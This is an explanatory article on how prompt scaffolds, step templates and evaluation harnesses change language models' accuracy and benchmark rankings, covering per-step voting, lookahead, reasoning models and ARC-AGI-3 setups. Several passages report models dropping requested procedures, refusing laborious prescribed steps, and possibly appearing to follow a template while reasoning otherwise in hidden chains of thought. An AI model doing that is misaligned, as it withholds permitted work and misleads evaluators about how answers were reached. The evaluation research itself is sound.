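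Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were list reversal, a chain of linear calculations, a problem about choosing numbers from a list, the Tower of Hanoi, multiplication and three kinds of addition. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves with ten disks and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution would not help. The prompt also explained how to choose the disk for move n from the position of the last 1 in n's binary form. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell along the formula's curve as they asked for more moves.

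The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition at all, because the accuracy rose and fell erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. They wrote a new prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split each number into digits and combine them in a fixed way. With this prompt, the model's accuracy followed the formula's curve. Prescribed steps can therefore make a model's errors more predictable by keeping its method constant, which helps evaluators even if accuracy doesn't improve.

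The good fit is stronger evidence about the pattern of errors than about their cause. The formula has two adjustable parameters for each model and task, and many curves that start flat and then fall would look similar. A version in which the errors partly cancel out fits about as well, and Raju and Netrapalli prefer theirs because its values of q are easier to interpret. They inferred the noise in attention from the scores and did not measure it inside the models. Their conclusion that the Tower of Hanoi failures are due to random errors and not to a failure of reasoning therefore goes too far. But a smooth decline that two parameters can describe makes a sudden breakdown less likely.

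If models fail because they mix up similar tokens, labeling the tokens should help. Raju and Netrapalli tried this on multiplication by having the model turn each number into a polynomial, so that 7869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and each digit is labeled with its place. The model multiplies the polynomials and turns the result back into a number. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with this prompt than either it or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The labels may not explain all of the improvement, since multiplying polynomials also lets the model leave all the carrying until the end. In either case, two correct algorithms for the same problem led to different error rates.

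### One step per call

Another way to keep irrelevant text out of a step is to give each step its own call to the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to solve the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call produces one move and the information that the next call needs. The prompt omits the rest of the history, so it stays short however long the puzzle is.

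Short prompts alone would not be enough, because even with 99.99% accuracy per move, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is essentially zero. But separating the steps makes it possible to check each one before going on. Meyerson and colleagues ask the model for the same step repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other. They also discard answers in the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong is more likely to have made other mistakes.

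If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For p = 99%, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate per step from one in a hundred to about one in a million, which gives roughly a one-in-three chance of completing all the moves. A lead of four raises that chance to 99% and needs only about four answers per step on average. Small improvements in the reliability of each step therefore greatly increase the length of task the system can complete. Meyerson and colleagues report that fairly small models without reasoning training are good enough for this.

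The same calculation shows why voting has to happen at each step. A model that writes the whole solution at once will almost never get all million moves right, so there would be no correct solution to vote for.

The experiment shows that a model can fail on a long list of moves even though it can make each of them, as the arithmetic suggests. It doesn't show that a model can solve a million-step puzzle by itself. People divided the puzzle into steps, a separate program passed on the positions and counted the votes, and the model made single moves very reliably.

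Meyerson and colleagues state that voting also depends on the right answer being reasonably likely at every step, with no wrong answer more likely. If the right answer comes up only 40% of the time against a single wrong one, more voting makes the result worse. Requiring a three-vote lead selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead selects it less than 2% of the time.

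### Hard steps

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, March 2026) found that a model can fail even on a simple puzzle with a known solution when it is given the correct strategy. Pushkin and Abbé put the strategy in every prompt and varied only how they divided the work. The model wrote the whole solution at once, wrote as much as it wanted before restarting from its latest position, or received a fresh prompt for every move, containing the strategy and the current position but none of the history.

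One move per call was generally the most reliable of these, but GPT-5.2 did better on larger Checker Jumping puzzles when it could write several moves before restarting. A fresh prompt for every move keeps old errors and irrelevant text from affecting the next move. However, if the model returns a wrong position, it can't recover, because the next call continues from that position with nothing to check it against.

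Voting across repeated attempts works better when errors are spread thinly across steps than when they are concentrated in a few. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, erred on at most 8% of attempts at any step, so voting works well. On Checker Jumping, nearly all steps were almost free of errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time, and voting on such a step tends to select the wrong answer. This happened with o4-mini from twelve checkers of each colour, and with GPT-5.2 at fifteen.

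The hard steps mostly involved writing the new position after a move and had little to do with choosing the move. When a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, o4-mini often left one out, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker to a long row of blue ones. To test whether updating the position was the main obstacle, Pushkin and Abbé had o4-mini choose moves and update positions as separate tasks, with 32 votes on each. Its accuracy on complete steps was close to its accuracy on updating positions alone. On the Tower of Hanoi, the errors were mainly in choosing the move, even though the prompt included the strategy. So applying a known rule to a particular position can itself cause errors.

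Pushkin and Abbé let the model look ahead to get past the hard steps. They first ask it for the next step several times and accept the answer if all the replies agree. If the replies differ, the model writes out the next eight steps from both the current position and the previous one. They discard any continuation that contradicts a step already taken, then take votes on the next step until one answer leads by three. The table shows how often each method solved Checker Jumping, in percent. The size is the number of checkers of each colour.

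| Model | Size | Moves | One step per call | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
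| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With lookahead, o4-mini could solve puzzles with thirteen checkers of each colour, up from eleven without it, but Qwen3-235B did better with plain voting at size 14. For the largest puzzles given to GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B, Pushkin and Abbé also had to take many more first answers at each step, because when they took fewer, the answers too often shared the same mistake.

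GPT-5.2 with voting solved size 16 in 96% of runs but size 13 in only 20%, although size 16 takes 93 more moves. It did well at both even sizes and badly at all three odd ones. If errors built up gradually, longer puzzles would be harder, so something about particular positions must cause the failures. Different models also had trouble with largely different steps, which suggests that the difficulty comes from how each model handles a position and not from the puzzle itself.

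Writing several moves in one response can help a model through a hard step. On its hardest step at size 15, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started from that position, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two or three steps earlier. The model seems to continue the pattern of the preceding positions it has just written correctly. A fresh prompt leaves out this recent history, which can be useful, so the smallest possible step is not always the best one. On easy steps, however, writing eight moves slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy.

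Combining answers from different starting points was the most important part of the method. At size 13, o4-mini scored 76% with the full method, 0% without this step, and 28% with this step but no lookahead. The full method also uses many more tokens. For a solution of 195 moves, o4-mini used about 460,000 tokens with one step per call, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with lookahead.

The newest model in these experiments, GPT-5.2, is already several versions old, and Pushkin and Abbé ran it at low reasoning effort. The puzzle sizes at which models fail are therefore out of date, and a current model might solve all of these puzzles in one go. The errors in copying long rows of identical checkers may have a simpler remedy than lookahead. Each disk in the Tower of Hanoi has its own number, but every checker is written as R or B. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the squares,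 much like labelling digits with powers of x, but they have not tested this.

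## Do prescribed steps still matter for models trained to reason?

Prescribed steps can still change how well a reasoning model performs, but they no longer determine how it reaches its answer. The model can solve the problem by any method in its own chain of thought before it writes anything in the format the prompt asks for. GPT-4o mini also departed from its template sometimes, but the departures were visible in its output.

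The parity template that asks for a "yes" or "no" after each letter kept GPT-4o mini at chance. A reasoning model could keep a running count in its own chain of thought, then write the yeses and noes as requested and answer correctly, so the template would appear to have worked. Similarly, a correct prescribed algorithm could appear to have produced an answer that the model reached in some other way.

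An evaluator often can't check whether a model followed the prescribed steps, because developers don't always show the full chain of thought. Google Cloud describes what its users see as a "summarized thought process", and a summary can easily omit details such as a count written after every letter. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* mentions reasoning that developers receive only in encrypted form. Asking the model to show its working in the answer doesn't always help either, since Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that some models may decline to write out their reasoning.

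### Do reasoning models follow the steps they receive?

Reasoning models sometimes drop a requested procedure, though it isn't clear how often. *AlgBench* (2026), a test of how well these models understand algorithms, has an error category for answers that abandon the requested algorithm, even if the replacement is correct. In some of these answers, the model tries every possibility instead of using the efficient method in the prompt. In others, it derives a formula and skips the procedure, or refuses to carry out laborious steps such as filling in a table of running sums.

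*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) reports a milder result from a small qualitative study of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. When given hints containing relevant procedures, the model rarely copied them. It usually restated the problem and derived the main steps itself, sometimes referring to the hint later.

Scoring only the final answer makes it hard to test whether a model followed a procedure. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tests models on short arithmetic procedures that they must carry out exactly as written, without reinterpreting or optimizing the steps. In one example, x is 5 and y is 8. The model has to add them (13), multiply by y (104), divide by y (13), subtract y (5) and multiply by y again (40). This procedure always gives x times y, so a model can get the same answer by multiplying 5 by 8. The prompt requires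 every intermediate value, which would reveal the shortcut, but it also requires the output to contain only the final answer, so a model that leaves out the steps is still following one of the two instructions.

Reasoning models may also need a different kind of help from a scaffold. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes how these models typically define the problem, break it into parts and go back over their work several times before deciding. Some of the research it reviews suggests that reasoning models outperform their base models mainly by exploring more varied solutions, and less by executing individual steps more accurately. If so, a plan is the help they need least from a scaffold, but making each step easier to execute might still help. Two earlier results fit this. Reasoning models gained nothing from a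 supplied algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, but Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately when the prompt had it turn the numbers into polynomials.

A reasoning model can also lose a correct answer by continuing after it has finished the necessary steps. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of models that handle images and text at every point and forced them to answer. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average. This probably overstates the loss, because choosing that stopping point requires knowing the right answer. A model that guessed independently at twenty points on a four-option question would almost certainly be right at least once. But guessing can't explain the whole loss, since the models lost correct answers about twice as often on questions without options (24% against 11%),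 where guesses are rarely right.

### "Think step by step" on science questions

The generic prompt now adds little for reasoning models, at least on multiple-choice science questions. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models. It found that even for older models, chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and logic, and that much of the gain came from better execution of symbolic steps.

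*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared five non-reasoning models with three reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly, without explanation or thinking, and another told it to think step by step.

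Among the ordinary models, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini had the smallest gain, 4.4 points, and it was not statistically significant. The reasoning models changed much less. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini gained 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3.

The prompt also made some models less consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest average gain, but the share of questions it got right all 25 times fell. That share fell by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and by 13.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Meincke and colleagues suggest that step-by-step answers vary more, which leads to occasional errors on easy questions. A model that answers a question correctly 97% of the time will get it right 25 times in a row only 47% of the time, so a small loss of reliability on many easy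 questions can greatly reduce the share.

Responses took 5 to 15 seconds longer for the ordinary models (an increase of 35% to 600%) and 10 to 20 seconds longer for the reasoning models (an increase of 20% to 80%).

The reasoning models had probably reasoned before answering under both prompts, so the small gains measure the effect of adding an instruction to their usual reasoning, not the effect of reasoning itself. The gains for the ordinary models also depend on using the direct prompt as the baseline. When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction, many models wrote out some reasoning anyway.

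Both studies tested generic chain of thought, so neither shows whether a prescribed algorithm helps. GPQA Diamond would be a poor test of that anyway, because its questions come from three sciences and share no procedure that a scaffold could prescribe. Meincke and colleagues report negligible differences between versions of their chain-of-thought prompt. The choice of steps can still matter, since it made a large difference on counting and sorting tasks.

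### Familiar problems with unusual conditions

Reasoning models can also fail by replacing part of the prompt with something more familiar. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested this on 164 problems that closely resemble well-known ones but have a different answer. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model dismissed this as trivial, decided the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and calculated the familiar Fibonacci sequence. In another, the model read a statement that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem and treated it as a typo.

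For the mathematical part, Jang and colleagues had a language model propose five altered versions of each of 220 competition-style problems. A second model and a human annotator checked that the new problems were valid and solvable, which left 84. The other 80 problems are puzzles. Each tested model attempted each problem 16 times.

The table shows accuracy in percent for four models that can run with their trained reasoning off or on. All the prompts included a request to reason step by step, so the models probably wrote some reasoning in both modes.

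| Model | Altered AIME problems | Altered MATH500 problems | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 → 29.6 | 47.1 → 30.6 | 67.7 → 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 → 20.8 | 53.5 → 23.3 | 64.5 → 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 → 46.1 | 49.8 → 48.0 | 65.9 → 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 → 46.7 | 36.0 → 32.0 | 73.3 → 52.8 |

All twelve scores fell when reasoning was on, but the size of the drop varied greatly by model. The Qwen models lost between 14 and 31 points. Gemini's losses are all within the reported margins of error, and so are Claude's on mathematics. Claude's loss on the puzzles is large, but the 80 puzzles use only ten basic ideas, so trouble with two or three of those ideas could account for it.

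To test whether models misread the altered conditions or understood and then overrode them, Jang and colleagues had another model judge whether the start of each response showed that the conditions had been understood. On the puzzles, 97% of Qwen3-235B's responses showed this with reasoning on and 86% with it off. Among those responses, accuracy was 38% with reasoning on and 74% with it off. With reasoning on, the model had usually noticed the altered condition and then reasoned its way back to the familiar problem.

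Cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning at 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%. Jang and colleagues also tried three hints saying that the problem contained no errors and that the model must follow it as written. These raised accuracy on the altered problems to between 36% and 43%. They emphasize that the rigid behaviour persisted, but the best hint raised accuracy by 13 points without lowering it on the original problems.

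These experiments change the conditions of a problem and leave the method to the model. A model that treats an odd condition as a typo could plausibly treat an odd step the same way, but the study didn't test this. A model that ignores a condition gets the wrong answer, but it can still get the right one if it ignores a bad step template. If a reasoning model scored equally well with good and bad steps, it might have ignored both.

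### Constraints on the answer

Chain of thought can make a model worse at obeying simple instructions, but most of the evidence comes from models not trained to reason. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions that combine several constraints, some of which depend on others.

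Asking for a chain of thought lowered the scores of 13 out of 14 models on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's score on IFEval fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, after reasoning, models often focused on the content and missed a word limit, or added an explanation that broke a rule. Reasoning helped in some cases, such as when the answer had to be in a strict format or use the letter q six times.

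For models trained to reason, the loss was between 0.1 and 1.9 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2%, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, scored 83.3%. The paper describes these drops as consistent, but differences this small may be chance, and DeepSeek-R1 also differs from DeepSeek-V3 in its other training. Adding a chain-of-thought prompt to small models already trained to reason lowered scores more. On IFEval, a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 3.1 points and one with 7 billion lost 5.8.

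A step template is also a constraint, but it applies to the model's reasoning. IFEval and ComplexBench check only the answer, so a model could meet all their requirements and still not reason through the prescribed steps.

### What developers advise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all recommend starting with the goal and leaving most of the method to the model. Their guides give almost no evidence for this, and none of the advice described here comes with test results. Anthropic says that a prompt such as "think thoroughly" often leads to better reasoning than a plan written by hand. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises against step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters", because instructions written for earlier models can add noise or narrow the model's search for a solution. OpenAI's older guide, *Reasoning best practices*, says that "think step by step" is unnecessary for reasoning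 models and can sometimes worsen their performance.

Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* recommends general instructions first and explicit steps if the result is disappointing. However, its example of step-by-step instructions is a follow-up question, with no steps, about what purpose a building's roof might serve.

The only relevant figures are in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*. In a sample of internal tests on coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut token use by 41% to 66%. OpenAI calls these figures directional. It recommends removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions. The results are evidence against cluttered prompts, but they do little to show whether a model should be given an algorithm.

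The hand-written plans that developers advise against may also be much vaguer than a correct algorithm. In an older guide, Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to identify the variables, set up the equation and solve for x. This outlines the algebra but doesn't specify what to write at each step, so it leaves nearly all the work to the model. The same guide says that Claude can still follow complex structured steps when necessary, and Anthropic's current guide recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters. That is the case when an evaluator wants to know whether a model can execute a particular procedure.

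Developers write this advice for people who want good results from a product. An evaluator may have good reason to ignore it, for instance to find out how much a model depends on being given the right method.

### Which older results still apply?

No one seems to have repeated the comparison of good steps, bad steps and no steps on a current reasoning model, so the effect of scaffold quality on the newest models is unknown.

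The original experiment could not be fully repeated on some of these models. GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns its reasoning off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and Claude Fable 5.2 always has thinking enabled. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from thinking at medium effort and above. Developers can turn reasoning off in other recent models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5, so researchers could use them to measure how a scaffold's effect changes when the same model reasons first.

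Until someone does this, the older figures shouldn't be applied to current models. The gains from good steps and the losses from bad ones were measured on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which had no separate reasoning stage where they could repair a poor template. The large improvements from "Let's think step by step" came from models that would otherwise have answered immediately. The finding that invalid demonstrations do little harm comes mostly from tests on 2022 models. Even the 2025 results on overridden conditions varied too much between models to be used to predict how a newer one will behave.

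The theory behind the older results holds up better. Reasoning models still have to write down intermediate results on long sequential problems, but they can do so in their own chain of thought. An incomplete template therefore does harm only if the model limits itself to the steps the template lists. Errors also still accumulate from step to step, whether the steps come from the template or the model.

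Bad steps may do either more or less harm as models improve. A stronger model is more likely to know a better method and use it. But OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts literally, and says GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at following long instructions and more sensitive to what is in its context. A model like that might follow a bad template that an older reasoning model would have ignored.

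## How can a scaffold distort a score or a ranking?

A benchmark score depends on the model, the task and the scaffold, though people usually quote it as if it reflected the model alone. A different scaffold can change the score, and if it helps some models more than others, it can also change their ranking.

An evaluator who uses a poor decomposition may conclude that a model lacks an ability it has. Someone who tested GPT-4o mini on parity with only the yes-or-no template would have reported that the model can't tell odd from even, though it scored 95.3% on lists of 20 letters with the running count. A high score shows that the model can do the task with at least one scaffold, but a low score doesn't rule out success with a different one.

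The opposite mistake is to credit the model with a plan that came from the prompt. GPT-4 solved about half of Stechly and colleagues' block-stacking problems when the prompt demonstrated a universal algorithm, but the researchers had already done most of the planning by supplying it. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 can often carry out the algorithm, but no evidence that it would have found the algorithm itself. Its score of 3.8% without help suggests that it usually wouldn't have.

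Neither score is wrong in itself. A company that wants a model to follow its written procedures should test the model with those procedures in the prompt. But it is a mistake to use that result to predict what the model will do when nobody has written a procedure.

### Is it fair to give every model the same scaffold?

Evaluators often keep the prompt constant to make a comparison fair. This removes one difference between the tests, but the prompt may still suit one model better than another. For two models A and B,

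A's lead with the scaffold = A's lead without it + (A's gain − B's gain).

The order changes whenever B gains more than A by a margin larger than A's original lead.

In the block-stacking results, a scaffold reversed the ranking of two models. With only the problem in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-4 by 15.3 points. The universal algorithm added 47.5 points to GPT-4's score and only 18.0 to GPT-4 Turbo's, which put GPT-4 ahead by 14.2. With 261 problems, neither lead is likely to be due to chance. Perhaps GPT-4 Turbo was better at finding a method and GPT-4 was better at following one, in which case both rankings are right but reflect different abilities.

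Leaving the scaffold out also favours some models, namely those that choose good steps without help, including models trained to reason. That is fine if choosing steps is part of what the evaluator wants to measure, but it confounds a comparison of how accurately models execute a procedure.

### Five prompting methods on six models

The broadest evidence on rankings comes from Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*. They tested six models on seven benchmarks, covering general reasoning, science, school mathematics and medicine. Their starting point was the usual prompt from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, which has no examples and no chain of thought. They then used DSPy, a programming framework that builds prompts from reusable parts, to produce four alternatives:

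- The same instruction in DSPy's format.
- That format with a request for step-by-step reasoning.
- BFRS, an optimiser that collects the model's own successful answers to training questions and searches for the best set of up to three to use as examples.
- MIPROv2, an optimiser that also has a model propose new instructions and searches for good combinations of instructions and examples.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in percent. Each figure has a margin of error of a little over 3 points.

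| Model | HELM prompt | DSPy format | Chain of thought | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

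Accuracy rose by an average of 6 points when each model used its best prompt. Picking the best of several scores after the test exaggerates a gain, but only slightly here, since using chain of thought for every model gives a gain of 5.7 points. The optimisers added almost nothing to that, as the average over all models and benchmarks was 66.2% with chain of thought and 66.3% with the optimisers.

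The gains were uneven. Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, gained 12.6 points with its best prompt, while o3-mini, the only reasoning model, gained 2.3. o3-mini's gain came with the DSPy format, before any request for reasoning. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more, o3-mini's lead over it shrank from about 6 points with the HELM prompt to about 3 when each model had its best prompt.

Aali and colleagues report that rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The table shows three of the reversals.

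| Benchmark | Models | HELM prompt | Best prompt for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | GPT-4o / Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1 / 84.0 | 90.7 / 84.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general reasoning) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3-mini | 76.3 / 77.1 | 80.6 / 78.4 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculation) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3-mini | 21.0 / 34.0 | 35.3 / 34.7 |

The GSM8K reversal is the most convincing. GPT-4o's later lead of 6.5 points exceeds the margin of error, while Gemini's original lead of 2.9 points was within it. The reversal doesn't depend on giving the models different prompts, since GPT-4o leads by 90.7% to 83.1% when both use chain of thought. It may have happened because Gemini was already writing out its working under the HELM prompt and so had little to gain, though the study doesn't test this.

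On MMLU-Pro, the two models' intervals overlap under either prompt, so their order is uncertain. On medical calculation, o3-mini had a clear 13-point lead under the original prompt, but the new prompt left Claude 0.6 points ahead, which is effectively a tie. An evaluator with only the HELM scores would have thought Claude was much worse at these calculations, when most of its deficit came from not being asked to write out the steps.

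The prompt did not change the overall order of the six models, which is the same in all five columns of averages. A ranking over many benchmarks may therefore be fairly stable even when the rankings on individual benchmarks are not, at least when the models are this far apart.

Averages can also hide large effects on individual models and benchmarks. Changing to the DSPy format raised average accuracy by less than a point, from 60.5% to 61.4%. But on the GPQA science questions, it raised Llama's score from 40.4% to 55.8%, and adding chain of thought then gave no further gain. On GSM8K, the same change cut Gemini's score from 84.0% to 77.3%. Automatic optimisation can also lower scores. On MMLU-Pro, Llama scored 56.5% with MIPROv2, 12 points below its score with plain chain of thought. The optimiser had only 35 training questions and 35 validation questions for that benchmark, which may explain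 the poor result.

In one side test, asking for a chain of thought raised Qwen3 4B's IFEval score from 65.4% to 75.3%, whereas Li, Yu and colleagues found that it usually lowers IFEval scores. The studies used different models and prompt formats, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

This evidence concerns prompts in general. Aali and colleagues did not compare a correct algorithm with a faulty one, and most of their benchmarks have no single algorithm to prescribe. They found that models gain unequally from the same prompt, so models would probably also gain unequally from the same step template. The block-stacking reversal is more direct evidence of this, but it comes from a single task.

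### The same model at 70% and at 100%

The software around a model can affect a comparison as much as the prompt does. A current example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people who are new to the game. A score of 100% means the model was at least as efficient as the human baseline on every level.

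ARC Prize uses two test setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal software, which lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The adapted setup adds the developer's own features for managing long conversations, such as keeping the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize reports the two sets of results separately because it says the setups "answer different evaluation questions".

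| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable's 97.7% is from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the other figures are from a news report, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). *Results* doesn't label the setups, but its scores for the other two models match their adapted scores, so Fable's is presumably an adapted score too.

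Fable leads on the standard setup, 11 points ahead of Astra and 31 ahead of Argon. On the adapted setup, Astra comes first and only about 2.5 points separate the three models. ARC Prize runs each test once, so differences of 2 or 3 points near the top of the scale are weak evidence about which model is better. Chance is much less likely to explain why the 31-point gap nearly disappeared.

The loss of earlier reasoning and messages probably explains much of the difference between the setups. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official setup discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to interpret the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the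 setup also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarizing old history instead of cutting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. Like an incomplete template, the official setup failed to pass on information that later steps needed.

OpenAI has an interest in a setup that raises its scores, but François Chollet, who created the benchmark, largely accepted the argument. The Decoder quotes him as saying that general-purpose settings are fair if they are available to all of a developer's API customers and were not developed for this benchmark. He conceded that letting developers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue". Adapting the setup avoids handicapping a model with unsuitable software, but the scores then reflect each developer's engineering as well as its model.

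The setup also changes how much thinking longer appears to help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at several levels of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. On the adapted setup, it stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that the model scored 96.7% on the adapted setup even with reasoning effort set to none. On the standard setup, the model may have spent much of its extra thinking repeating work it had already done. The adapted scores are so close to the maximum that they couldn't show much benefit from effort in any case.

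Comparing scores across the two setups exaggerates progress. Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one, and TNW acknowledges that its own did so too. With the standard setup for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large improvement in two months.

The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two models had different setups and played different games. OpenAI used the public games, while ARC Prize's leaderboard uses a set that it doesn't publish. With the official setup, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones, so the choice of games could account for some of the difference between Sol and Opus 5.

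### When the setup supplies the method

Keeping a model's reasoning gives it back its own work, but a setup can also add its designers' ideas. ARC Prize keeps custom setups off its official leaderboard because, as The Decoder explains, it wants to measure the intelligence of the model and not that of the people who built a system for the task. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a handmade setup and 0% on an unfamiliar game, where the strategy behind the high score didn't carry over.

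Schema, the setup in Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), prescribes a more general method. The model identifies the objects in the game, writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33% with the standard setup. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. Keeping the better of two runs can at most double an average score, so the reruns explain only a small part of the rise.

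Retaining Sol's reasoning and summarizing its history had raised its score only to 38.3%. Most of the rise from there to 95.35% presumably came from the prescribed method, the ability to run programs, or both. Sol still had to discover the rules of each game, so the higher score is evidence of considerable ability, but Sol didn't have to come up with the idea of treating the game as a program to write and test.

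GPT-6 Astra seems to have found a similar approach by itself. ARC Prize observed it turning games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the state and plan its actions. The two models' best scores are close, although they come from different sets of games. The scores alone don't show that people supplied the general method to the other model, while Astra found it without them.

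### Comparisons with people

Comparisons between models and people have the same problem, because people rarely take a test without preparation. In a 2022 paper, *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, Andrew Lampinen examined an earlier finding that models were worse than people at sentences with nested clauses. In such sentences, several words can separate a verb from the noun it must agree with. The earlier experiments had given people instructions and training but had given the models neither.

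Lampinen gave large language models a short prompt with much less content than the human training. The models then did better than the people and also handled sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. Lampinen's new analysis of the human data suggests that people may at first have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences. The original comparison therefore measured the effect of training as well as the difference between people and models.

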